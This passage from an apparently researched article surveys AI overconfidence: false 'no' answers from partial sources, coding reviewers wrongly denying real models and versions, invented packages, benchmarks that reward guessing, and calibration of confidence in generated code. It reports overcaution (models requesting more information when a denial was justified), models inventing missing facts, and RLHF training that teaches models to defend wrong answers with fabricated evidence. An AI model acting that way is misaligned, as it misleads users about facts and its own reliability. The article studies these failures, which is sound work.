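The models hardly distinguished implicitly complete sources, such as a "master index", from implicitly partial ones, such as a "highlights digest". With the rules, Haiku answered "no" for 82% of the complete sources and 72% of the partial ones, and Gemma answered "no" for every source of both kinds. Across the three models and four main prompts, the difference between the two rates never exceeded 18 percentage points. Min and colleagues describe the models as good at recognising complete sources and bad at recognising partial ones, but a model that answers "no" to nearly everything will score well on complete sources whether or not it recognises them.

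In the structured answers, the model had to describe the scope of the question, describe what the evidence covered and how completely, and then judge whether the evidence covered the whole question. In 45–72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, the first error was in the description of the evidence. The models often misjudged which kind of source they had before they reached the final inference.

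### From invented records to real documents

CROWN-QA also has 1,599 items from real documents, made from 533 questions, each with three versions of the evidence. The items based on drug labels are the closest to a software reference. The model is asked whether the Warnings and Precautions section of a label contains a certain phrase. It sees the whole section, one numbered subsection, or the label's opening Highlights, which state that they are incomplete.

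With rules and reasoning, all three models answered "unknown" every time they saw only a subsection, and "no" for 95–100% of the whole sections. They did worse on lists of conference papers. Given the same prompt and only a selection of titles from the relevant proceedings, Qwen answered "unknown" about two thirds of the time, Haiku 28% and Gemma 3%. If this carries over to software, a model is more likely to draw a false "no" from a tutorial than from the reference for one module.

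The effect of a prompt also varied with the document. Rules without reasoning made Qwen answer "unknown" for every list of papers, even the complete ones, although the same rules had lowered its under-closure on the invented records.

The documents included no software manuals. All three models are small, so the leading models of late 2026 may do much better. For real documents, the models were asked only whether the text contains an exact phrase, whereas the developer wants to know what the library can do. The models also had only two labels to choose from, so they couldn't give an estimate such as 62%.

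### When the prompt states what is complete

Many models make the opposite error when the prompt specifies which facts are complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested this with 320 scenarios. In one, a rule allows a service to go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The record shows that the service passed the tests but doesn't mention approval.

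Each scenario comes in three versions. The answer to whether the service may deploy is "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "false" under the closed-world assumption. In the local version, the prompt specifies which kinds of fact are complete, and a missing fact is false only if it belongs to one of those kinds.

In the local version, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 made no over-closure errors, answering "unknown" whenever the kind of fact in question was open. But when the prompt declared that kind of fact complete, they gave the correct "false" only 50–62% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 Meta model, got almost everything right, so the task was clear enough. The smaller Llama 4 Scout was correct on only 5% of the cases that called for a local "false".

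Models can also be too cautious. In a variant where the model had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, the two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium asked for more information in 21–23% of the cases where the record already justified a denial. A coding agent that did the same would keep searching for an option after reading a full reference that rules it out.

Belardinelli and colleagues also split the facts between a complete source and a partial one. In this format, DeepSeek V4 Flash treated a gap in the partial source as "false" in 30% of the relevant cases, although it never made this error with a single source. A model that is too cautious in one format can therefore wrongly answer "no" in another.

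The two benchmarks used different models, so comparing them can't show why their results differ. One plausible reason is that ClosureBench prompts state that facts are open by default and list the exceptions, whereas CROWN-QA's hardest items require the model to infer that a highlights digest is incomplete. Software documentation is usually closer to those CROWN-QA items, since a tutorial seldom lists what it omits.

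The prompt's writer can supply that information. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists some of the company's products, then states that the model's product knowledge ends there, that details may have changed, and that the model should send people to the website for anything else. Under these instructions, the model should not conclude that an unlisted product does not exist, though the prompt alone can't show how reliably the model follows them.

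### When the incomplete source is the model's memory

A model's training data ends at some date, so its memory is an incomplete source for anything newer. That memory alone isn't enough to justify a flat "that doesn't exist" about a recent release.

*FALSE BUG*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, reports such a case from June 2025. BugBot, Cursor's automatic code reviewer, flagged a valid model name as an error, writing that "Claude 4" does not exist and that calls to the model would fail. The user guessed that BugBot ran on an older model and that its prompt didn't include the date.

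Version numbers cause similar trouble. *fix(code-reviewer): require tool verification before asserting facts about external systems* (Jamie-BitFlight, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that relied on its training data for the version numbers of GitHub Actions, the reusable steps in GitHub's automated workflows. Its advice led to downgrades of correct versions. The proposed fix requires the reviewer to check with a tool before making any claim about a version. In *introducing aver* (2026), another developer describes writing a program to catch outdated versions of these steps after seeing a model consistently suggest them.

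Some models have even rejected the current date. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, quotes the model's reasoning about a script in April 2025. The model treated 2025 as far in the future and attributed the date to a wrong clock on the user's machine. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), Gemini 3 denied that it was 2025 when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it that November, a day before release. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* attributes the denial to training data that ran only through 2024 and a missing internet connection. Gemini 3 accepted the date once it could look things up. A coding agent that makes the same error might mistake a correct timestamp or a recent release for an error and change it.

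These individual reports show that false denials happen, but not how often, because people rarely post about the times a model correctly said that something doesn't exist. Abstention rates don't measure the frequency of false denials either. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that models refused between 13% (Gemma 3-4B) and 99% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of questions about events after their training data ended, but a model that refuses such a question may still reject the event when it appears in a user's file.

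### Supplying the current documentation

Giving a model the current documentation helps with outdated knowledge, but older models often failed to use what they were given. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries from versions released after December 2023. The changes covered 97 new functions, 128 modified functions, and 45 functions that the libraries had removed or advised against using. The study gave each model a description of each change and asked for a working example.

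With only the description, 75% of the examples used the change at least in part, and 43% of those ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%. Among the examples that ignored the change, 16% used the old function. Prompts that made the models reason or check their own code raised the share that ran by about 11 percentage points. The models included CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, so the percentages are weak evidence about current coding agents. An agent that can run its code would also see many of these failures.

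Outdated knowledge does the most damage where libraries change quickly. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 generated files, most of them for frameworks such as LangChain, which developers use to build applications on language models. In 84 files, there were errors in the import statements, the lines that load outside code. The most common error, 93 of 228, was giving the wrong location for something that did exist. Another 28 imports named something that didn't exist, and 17 relied on outdated interfaces. A system that retrieved current documentation and tested the code cut library errors by 38–55% across five models, including GPT-5.

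The newest documentation can also be wrong for the installed version. *BeyondSWE* (2026) describes an agent that had to fix a project tied to old versions of Django, a web framework. The agent assumed that a newer setting applied, searched for evidence of it, and ended up with a modern pattern that didn't suit the project, even though the project's files contained the version constraints. Whether something is possible therefore depends on the installed version, and even a complete reference for version 5 can't justify saying that it's impossible in version 3.

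### Features and packages that don't exist

Models also make the opposite mistake, presenting things that don't exist as real. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, named software packages that don't exist. In 199,840 responses to programming questions, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, depending on the model. All five models had 104 invented names in common. An attacker who registers such a name can get harmful code onto the machine of a developer who installs the suggested package.

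These errors are easier to count than false denials because PyPI and npm, the public registries for Python and JavaScript packages, list what they host. Earlier versions of the study still overcounted them. Churilov had treated a name as invented if it was missing from lists compiled in 2025, so the count included real packages registered later. It also included some correct import statements that use a different name from the package. Checking against the live registries and correcting the import names lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

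The earlier count was an example of over-closure by people, and the new procedure shows what a justified "no" can require. Churilov looked up each name in two ways and counted it as absent only if both lookups found nothing in each of two rounds, at least 12 hours apart. If the methods disagreed, he left the name as "unknown". He also compared registration dates with the time of each response, because a model had still invented a package's name if the package was registered only afterwards.

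### Documented as impossible, undocumented, or tried and failed

"That won't work" can rest on different kinds of evidence. If a charting library's reference says the data can't be changed after the chart is drawn, the approach is documented as impossible, and a confident "no" is reasonable for that version. If the reference doesn't mention updates, the feature is undocumented, and the strength of a "no" depends on how complete the reference is.

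A failed attempt is evidence about that attempt in that environment, and the failure may have a trivial cause. In one example from Majdoub and colleagues, GPT-5.2 wrote code that imported a LangChain tool for loading PDF files from a location the library no longer used. The import would fail, and a developer might conclude that LangChain had dropped the tool, when it had only moved. Programmers also misdiagnose failures. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) quotes one who thought that code from GitHub's Copilot passed the wrong type of data to a function, when Copilot had actually called the wrong function.

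Checking another source can fail in the same way. Jamie-BitFlight's proposed fix included a command that lists a project's releases on GitHub. But many projects mark their versions with tags and never publish a release, according to Copilot's review of the proposal. The command would find nothing for those projects, and a reviewer that took this as proof that a version didn't exist would be repeating the original mistake.

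## Why do models sound surer than their evidence allows?

Models sound too sure partly because of how developers test and train them. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", and human raters tend to mark down hedged answers. Models also learn to write from text in which words of doubt reflect the habits of human writers rather than the information the model has. Evidence supports each of these explanations, but how much each contributes is unknown. Researchers also disagree about whether an overconfident model has some internal sign of uncertainty that its answer leaves out.

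### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep guessing for the same reason that students bluff in exams. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess never does worse than "I don't know", however unsure the model is. Suppose a test asks which function in the charting library updates a single data point, and a model is 20% sure of its best guess. Guessing earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

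A penalty for errors changes this. As with the 3-point penalty earlier, guessing then pays only above a certain confidence. For a penalty of *L* points and a confidence of *p*, the condition is:

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score of a guess at 20% confidence | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 20% |
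| 1 | −0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.0 | 90% |

Read the other way, a test that wants answers only above a threshold *t* should deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, where a patch either passes a project's tests or fails. A coding agent that reports that it could not find the bug gets the same score as one that submits a broken fix.

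The effect shows up in rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, used the same questions to see which kind of test would favour a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. They tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With ordinary questions, the method lowered both errors and accuracy, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would count it as a step backwards. When each question stated how errors and abstentions would count, the method improved the score at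 every penalty. (With no penalty, it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

This is good evidence of what leaderboards reward, but weaker evidence that they made the models overconfident, because the experiment did not train the same model under two scoring rules. Models that compete on the same leaderboards also differ widely. On the AA-Omniscience test, Gemini 4 Argon declined to answer far more often than GPT-6 Astra when it didn't know the answer, so developers evidently have some freedom to resist the incentive.

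The four models abstained more when told that abstaining earned more credit, but still not enough. When that credit was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the two-answer method, which is worse than if they had never answered. Either they overestimated their chance of being right, or they guessed despite a low estimate.

### What raters and reward models prefer

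Developers also train chat models on human preferences, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then pushes the chat model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer confident wording or reward models score it higher, the chat model will learn to use it whether or not the facts justify it.

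Human raters seem to find fewer errors in assertive answers, according to *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), though this could be because better answers also tend to sound more assertive. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) controlled for answer quality by attaching different confidence scores to identical answers. The reward models consistently rated an answer higher when it had a higher confidence score, even if the dataset labelled that answer as the worse of a pair.

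When confidence is expressed in words, the bias is mostly against doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with words such as "definitely" 0.82, and hedged statements even less. Human raters also marked down hedges and slightly preferred plain text to emphatic text. Training on such preferences would favour a flat "no" about the charting library over both "probably not" and "definitely not".

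The same work found that models trained with RLHF used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while base models (trained only to predict text) and instruction-tuned models used more hedges. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* compared Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command, which was not, and found preliminary signs that RLHF had raised assertiveness more than quality, though the two models also differed in other ways.

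Later work suggests that small biases can grow during training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced reward models' preference for superficial features, such as length and lists, to slight patterns in their training data. RLHF then appears to magnify these patterns. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several such features at once, so correcting one can push training toward another. It also cites Wen and colleagues' finding that RLHF raised human approval with little change in correctness, and taught models to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented.

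Much of the direct evidence on confident wording dates from 2023 and 2024, and developers may have changed their reward models since. Kalai and colleagues also point to evidence that RLHF reduces some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, a benefit that counting hedges does not measure. A model can become both more accurate and more overconfident if the confidence of its wording rises faster than its accuracy.

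### What pretraining leaves out

Before any of this, a model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces false statements even if the text contains none. The proof turns the language model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. Then the share of the model's output that is false has a lower bound:

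$$\text{error rate} \geq 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The misclassification rate is how often the classifier is wrong on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. The last term, δ, is small when the model's probabilities fit the training text, as they should after pretraining. The ratio of valid statements to errors, |*V*|/|*E*|, is small for facts such as birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So if the classifier misjudges 10% of such statements, nearly 20% of what the model generates will be false.

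Models are expected to make more errors on facts that appear rarely in their training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model straight out of pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

Later training can do better than this bound, since a model that always said "I don't know" would state nothing false. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Santosh Vempala says that such training could in principle eliminate these errors. His claim is compatible with a proof by Xu and colleagues, cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any departure from the true answer, which would include "I don't know", so their proof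 limits what a model can get right but doesn't limit how often it can admit that it doesn't know.

The bound explains why models make false statements, but not why they make them without hedging. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, using a small model trained only on Classical Chinese texts, without RLHF. They gave it 92 prompts about real historical events, 92 about invented ones, and 92 that added an invented act to a real event. In one of the third kind, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, which he really did, and then presents the art of flying, which is invented.

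The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. It averaged 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixed ones. Yet the model used phrases of doubt in only 3.5% of its replies to questions outside its training, compared with 8.3% for familiar ones. This is because officials in the old texts it was trained on often begin with a formula such as "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer confidently, and the model reproduced the formula when a question resembled those texts. The difference between the two rates is only suggestive, because the seven measurements came from successive stages of one training run.

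Chen and colleagues repeated the tests on four English and three Japanese models. Six of the eight models, all but the two smallest Japanese ones, had higher perplexity for invented history. None of the eight hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions. The largest, GPT-2 XL, gave the population of Mars as 6.6 billion.

The researchers conclude that models need explicit training, such as RLHF, to say "I don't know". That fits their results, but their largest model has only 1.56 billion parameters, and they detected doubt by counting keywords. Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of what a model knows. The phrase for a real campaign appeared 40 times in the training text, while the phrase for an invented one never appeared, so unfamiliar wording could explain some of the difference in perplexity. For the English and Japanese models, the two tests also used different questions, so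 the high perplexity and the lack of expressed doubt were not measured on the same items.

Together with the RLHF findings, this suggests that preference training has mixed effects. It may remove hedges, but a base model's hedges seem to carry little information.

### What "very likely" is worth

When a chat model does hedge, the developer needs to know whether its answer is less likely to be right. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) used people's ratings of thousands of phrases to convert models' wording into confidence scores. They then measured how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones on SimpleQA. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

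| Model | Wording, plain question | Wording, told to hedge if unsure | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

GPT-5's wording revealed almost nothing about whether it was right, even when the prompt asked for hedges, but its numerical confidence was fairly informative. The reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 4. Each model could therefore give a useful signal in one form but not the other. Abstentions counted as zero confidence, so some of Claude's improvement when asked to hedge may come from declining more questions rather than choosing better hedges.

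These scores assume that a model uses phrases as people do. But a model might have its own consistent usage, in which "perhaps" always goes with 80% confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested for this in 13 models on 11 datasets. For each sentence with a phrase such as "I think", Liu and Cohan sampled more answers to the same question and measured the share that did not contradict the sentence. They averaged these shares to get the phrase's confidence value for that model and task.

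The values were fairly stable within a task but shifted between tasks, and different phrases had similar values. For most models, the phrases ranked in a similar order across tasks. However, the ranking included unhedged sentences as if "no hedge" were a phrase. Without them, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these two models, whether an answer contains a hedge is much more informative than which hedge it contains. The prompt had told the models to use such phrases when uncertain, an instruction most users don't give.

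The probability a reader takes from a phrase can also differ greatly from how often the model is right when it uses that phrase. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases, then fitted a separate set of values that best predicted when GPT-4o was right. People take "very likely" to mean 85%, but its fitted value on a set of science questions was 36%. For "almost certain", the two values were 92% and 68%. People read "I think" as a weak claim, at 63%, but its fitted value was 71%, so it was a better sign than "very likely" that GPT-4o was right.

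The exact figures are unreliable. The fitted value for plain "likely" was 0%, and several phrases shared identical values, which suggests that GPT-4o used some of them only a few times. The fitted values also come from GPT-4o's record of right and wrong answers, so they don't measure what the phrases "mean" to it. People's values still predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school-level maths problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, meaning that its wrong answers tended to come with slightly more confident phrases than its right ones.

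### Reasoning models that find the flaw and answer anyway

AbstentionBench found cases where models expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final reply. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, examined this in five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models unsolvable maths problems, for example ones missing a key number, and told them not to add assumptions and to answer "I don't know" if information was lacking. The models answered "I don't know" on between 17% and 54% of the problems.

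Some models failed by inventing the missing information. In one problem about the price of an appliance, the model added a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the question. Others repeated the same reasoning until they reached their output limit, often after writing that the problem might lack information.

The researchers tested whether the models had detected the flaw by interrupting them partway through their reasoning and asking for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model would otherwise have reasoned in circles, it correctly abstained. The researchers also trained probes on the models' internal states to distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Most of the probes were more than 80% accurate by the end of the reasoning.

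"Err knowingly" is a strong description of these results. By the end, a model may already have written that information is missing, so the probe only has to detect what is in the text. The researchers also asked the models to explain why a problem was unanswerable, which revealed that something was wrong with it. When a model failed to abstain, it had given "I don't know" a lower probability at the interruptions than when it succeeded, which suggests a weaker signal. The signal was still useful. Monitoring it and prompting the model to abstain raised one model's abstention rate from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell by only one percentage point.

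Longer reasoning sometimes helps models express doubt. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5's hedges matched its accuracy better when it reasoned before answering than when it answered immediately. All their questions had answers, though, so the study tested how well GPT-5 could judge its own memory, not whether it could recognize questions that made no sense.

### Is the uncertainty missing or unsaid?

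The strongest evidence that models leave uncertainty unstated comes from experiments that change a model's tone without changing what it has learned. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared internal states within each of three small open models on questions that drew hedged answers and questions that drew confident ones. Shifting a model's states in the direction of the average difference made its answers more doubtful, and shifting them the opposite way made its answers more confident.

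Researchers compared how much doubt a model expressed with how much the meaning of its answers varied when they asked the same question repeatedly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two was 0.59 on one set of trivia questions but only 0.05 on another. Adjusting the tone to match the variation cut its confident wrong answers from 32% to 22% on average. The share of right answers fell by about two points, and refusals rose from 19% to 28%. So the variation indicated likely errors that the original wording didn't reflect.

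For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Each reply looked certain, and only comparing them showed that the model was guessing.

Other results suggest that the signal itself is sometimes missing or wrong. In the case of the vomiting newborn, the untrained Qwen3.5-9B was almost certain that the history alone was enough, although it was usually wrong. That confidence came from the model's token probabilities, so a reluctance to write hedges can't explain it. Further training lowered it, but this doesn't show whether the training brought out a judgement the model already had or taught it a new one. Probes raise the same difficulty, because a probe trained on thousands of labelled examples may supply some of the judgement itself. A probe's success also doesn't prove that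 the model uses the information when it writes an answer.

Both accounts could be right for different questions. If a developer asks about the charting library in ten fresh conversations and gets six "no"s and four "yes"es, the model was already uncertain, and a better prompt or better training might have made its answers show that. But ten identical "no"s could all rest on one mistake, with nothing inside the model to mark the answer as doubtful. In that case, asking the model to express its uncertainty won't help, and the developer will learn more by running the ten-line script.

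## How is confidence in generated code measured, and how good is it?

Models are usually overconfident about the code they write. A few hundred tested examples can be used to correct their average confidence, but the corrected scores are often little help to a developer trying to identify which programs will fail. Most of the evidence comes from small or older models, and nearly all of it concerns code that a computer can test, not advice.

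### What a test can settle

Calibration research on code runs thousands of generated programs against tests. Each program passes or fails, so no human has to mark the answers, and a correct solution counts however the model wrote it. Comparing the text with a known solution is much stricter. Spiess and colleagues had GPT-3.5 complete missing lines of code and found that about half of the lines that passed the tests differed from the original.

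Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident can depend on how correctness is measured. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on repairing 1,041 security flaws. Of its repairs, 9.7% matched the human fix exactly, while 72.9% satisfied an automatic checker. A model that gave every repair a 50% chance of being correct would be about 40 percentage points overconfident if judged by exact match, but about 23 points underconfident if judged by the checker.

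Test results can also be wrong. In Spiess and colleagues' data, about 7% of the completions identical to the original line failed, because some tests depended on the network or on the order in which they ran. Weak tests can pass incorrect code. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) describes a program that should compare every pair of items in a list but compares only neighbours. The paper's tests caught the error, but a test in which the matching items were neighbours would not have.

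A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show how close a program came to being correct. In an example from Gros and Devanbu, GPT-4o got one token wrong, a ">=" on the third line, and the whole function counts as a failure. Code that works can still be unsafe. In the security study by Siddiq and colleagues, only 31–44% of working programs also withstood an attack, depending on the model. Those tasks were chosen to invite security flaws, so the share is probably higher in everyday code.

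### One measurement, step by step

The models in Spiess and colleagues' 2024 study (GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2) are history now, but later work follows much the same procedure. Their test of GPT-3.5 on line completion went like this:

1. They chose 1,988 functions from 50 open-source Python projects. The projects' own tests ran every line of these functions, so a wrong line had a good chance of causing a failure.
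2. GPT-3.5 completed a line in each function. The researchers took the average probability of its tokens as its confidence.
3. They ran the tests, and 33% of the completions passed.
4. They sorted the completions into ten bins by confidence.
5. They scored the match. ECE was 0.46 and the Brier score was 0.41, while a constant forecast of 33% would have had a Brier score of 0.22.
6. They rescaled the confidences, fitting the correction on four fifths of the data and applying it to the remaining fifth, then rotating until every fifth had its turn. ECE fell to 0.04 and the Brier score to 0.20.

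The split in the last step matters because a correction fitted and scored on the same answers would partly be fitting their accidents.

Calibration results depend heavily on which measure of confidence researchers use. When GPT-3.5 wrote whole functions for a set of basic Python problems, 72% passed. The average token probability had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.14, which makes the model look moderately well calibrated. The product of the same probabilities, which shrinks with every token, had an ECE of 0.71 and makes the model look severely underconfident.

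### What Platt scaling can and can't fix

The correction in step 6 was Platt scaling. It passes each confidence *c* through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, *w* and *β*:

$$c' = \sigma(wc + \beta), \quad \text{where} \quad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The weight *w* spreads the confidences out or squeezes them together, and *β* moves them all up or down. A computer picks the two values that best predict the outcomes of answers already tested.

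Of the twenty patches in the first section, six of the ten at 90% confidence passed, as did five of the ten at 60%. The best fit to these results is *w* ≈ 1.35 and *β* ≈ −0.81. For a patch at 90%, 1.35 × 0.9 − 0.81 is about 0.4, which the curve converts to 60%. For a patch at 60%, the sum is 0, which the curve converts to 50%. ECE on these patches falls from 0.20 to zero.

AUROC stays at 0.55, though, because scaling with a positive *w* leaves the patches in the same order. A negative *w* reverses the order, which helps only if the failures originally had higher confidence than the successes. If the original confidence is unrelated to the outcome, the best *w* is close to zero and every patch gets a confidence close to the overall success rate, which is the bucket collapse described in the first section.

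Something close to this happened to several signals in the 2024 study. Scaling cut ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, averaged over all models, tasks and types of confidence. But after scaling, GPT-3.5's verbalized confidence in its line completions had a skill score of zero, no better than the constant forecast. Scaling could also need more than 64 tested answers before it helped, and it transferred poorly to a different task. When Spiess and colleagues fitted it on line completions and applied it to whole functions, average ECE was 0.54, compared with 0.08 when they fitted it on whole functions.

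Rathnasuriya and Yang found the same weakness in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On one set of Python problems, Platt scaling improved CodeLlama's Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248. CodeLlama solved 46% of the problems, so its scaled confidence did no better than a forecast of 46% for every program, which also scores 0.248.

Seventeen signals based on the generated code were tested, including token probabilities, disagreement between samples and the opinion of another model. The best signal for each combination of model and test had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, but which signal was best varied. These figures are optimistic because the best signal was picked after the results were known, while a developer would have to choose one in advance. Six other signals, available before the model writes any code, mostly had an AUROC of 0.62 or lower.

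On harder problems that required software libraries, CodeLlama's failing programs had a slightly higher average token probability (95.6%) than its passing ones (94.3%). It solved 6.5% of these problems overall, but none of the quarter in which it was most confident.

### Finding the line that is wrong

Even an accurate confidence score for a whole 40-line function is of limited use, because it doesn't show the developer where the mistake is. Gros and Devanbu therefore measured confidence line by line. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote solutions to 1,775 problems, of which GPT-4o solved 46%. The researchers gave two stronger models the hidden tests and had them try to repair each failed program with as few changes as possible. They kept the smallest patch that passed and counted the lines it changed as wrong. When no patch worked, they compared the program with a reference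 solution, if one existed.

A line's confidence is then the probability that the repair leaves it unchanged. The table gives the results for GPT-4o's code. The skill score is the improvement in Brier score over a constant forecast.

| Source of confidence | AUROC | ECE before scaling | ECE after | Skill before | Skill after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.01 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
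| Agreement with five further samples | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| Number stated for each line | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.11 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| Probe on a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Probe on a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

After scaling, token probability has the lowest ECE in the table but almost no skill, which is another case of bucket collapse. GPT-4o's stated confidence ranked lines much better, but its raw values were far off.

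The probes did best, and they didn't need access to GPT-4o because they used the internal states of a small open model that was given GPT-4o's code. However, the probes in the table were trained and tested on problems from the same collections. When Gros and Devanbu trained probes only on the other, more artificial problems and tested them on realistic functions from GitHub projects, the skill score was at most 0.08, even after scaling. On those functions, GPT-4o's stated confidence scored 0.03, and agreement between samples, the easiest method to set up, scored highest at 0.19.

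The hardest failures may be missing from these results. The study excluded about 400 of GPT-4o's 953 failed programs because it had neither a working patch nor a reference solution for them.

### Confidence in small changes to existing code

Lin and colleagues tested the lowest token probability as a measure of confidence because a model editing existing code mostly copies, so one uncertain token barely changes the average. Suppose a revision has 200 tokens, and the model gives 199 of them a probability of 99% and the crucial one 30%. The average is 98.7%, but the minimum is 30%.

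They tested it on 14 open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and three kinds of revision: 777 bug fixes, the 1,041 security repairs, and 900 changes requested by human code reviewers. For bug fixes, Platt scaling of the minimum token probability gave an ECE of 0.04–0.07 when a fix had to match the human one exactly. The scaled confidences covered five to nine of the ten bins. With the average token probability, five of the models had all their confidences in a single bin, and the others had theirs in two or three.

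That spread lets developers filter fixes by confidence. CodeLlama 70B matched 40.5% of the human bug fixes. Its scaled average probability never rose much above that, so a developer who wanted to see only fixes with at least a 70% chance of being right would have seen none. The minimum probability, with a refined form of scaling, allowed thresholds up to 73%.

The refinement, local Platt scaling, groups similar revisions into clusters and fits a separate *w* and *β* to each. Revisions from different clusters go through different curves, so their order can change and the ranking can improve. The refinement made little difference to bug fixes but helped more with the reviewers' requests, where it cut CodeLlama 70B's ECE from 0.21 to 0.10. Lin and colleagues seem to have chosen the cluster settings based on results on the test data, though, so a developer should expect a smaller gain.

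The lowest probability doesn't always point to an error. A reviewer's request can often be met in several ways, and a model that spreads its probability over several correct options will have a low minimum. For these requests, the average usually ranked the revisions better. Using the lowest probabilities also doesn't work reliably for whole programs. Rathnasuriya and Yang averaged the least probable tenth of the tokens in each of CodeLlama's programs, and after scaling, this measure had a skill score of 0.004 on the set of problems of which CodeLlama solved 46%.

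### Code that looks safe to the model that wrote it

Siddiq and colleagues asked three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next, how likely their own code was to be secure. They used 100 Python tasks, each designed to invite a particular kind of flaw. Every model wrote 20 programs per task at each of six temperatures (a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is), for a total of 12,000 programs per model. A program counted as secure if it passed its functional tests and an attack on it failed.

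The researchers obtained confidence in four ways:

- **Token probabilities.** These had an ECE of about 0.80 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. Qwen's provider did not supply them.
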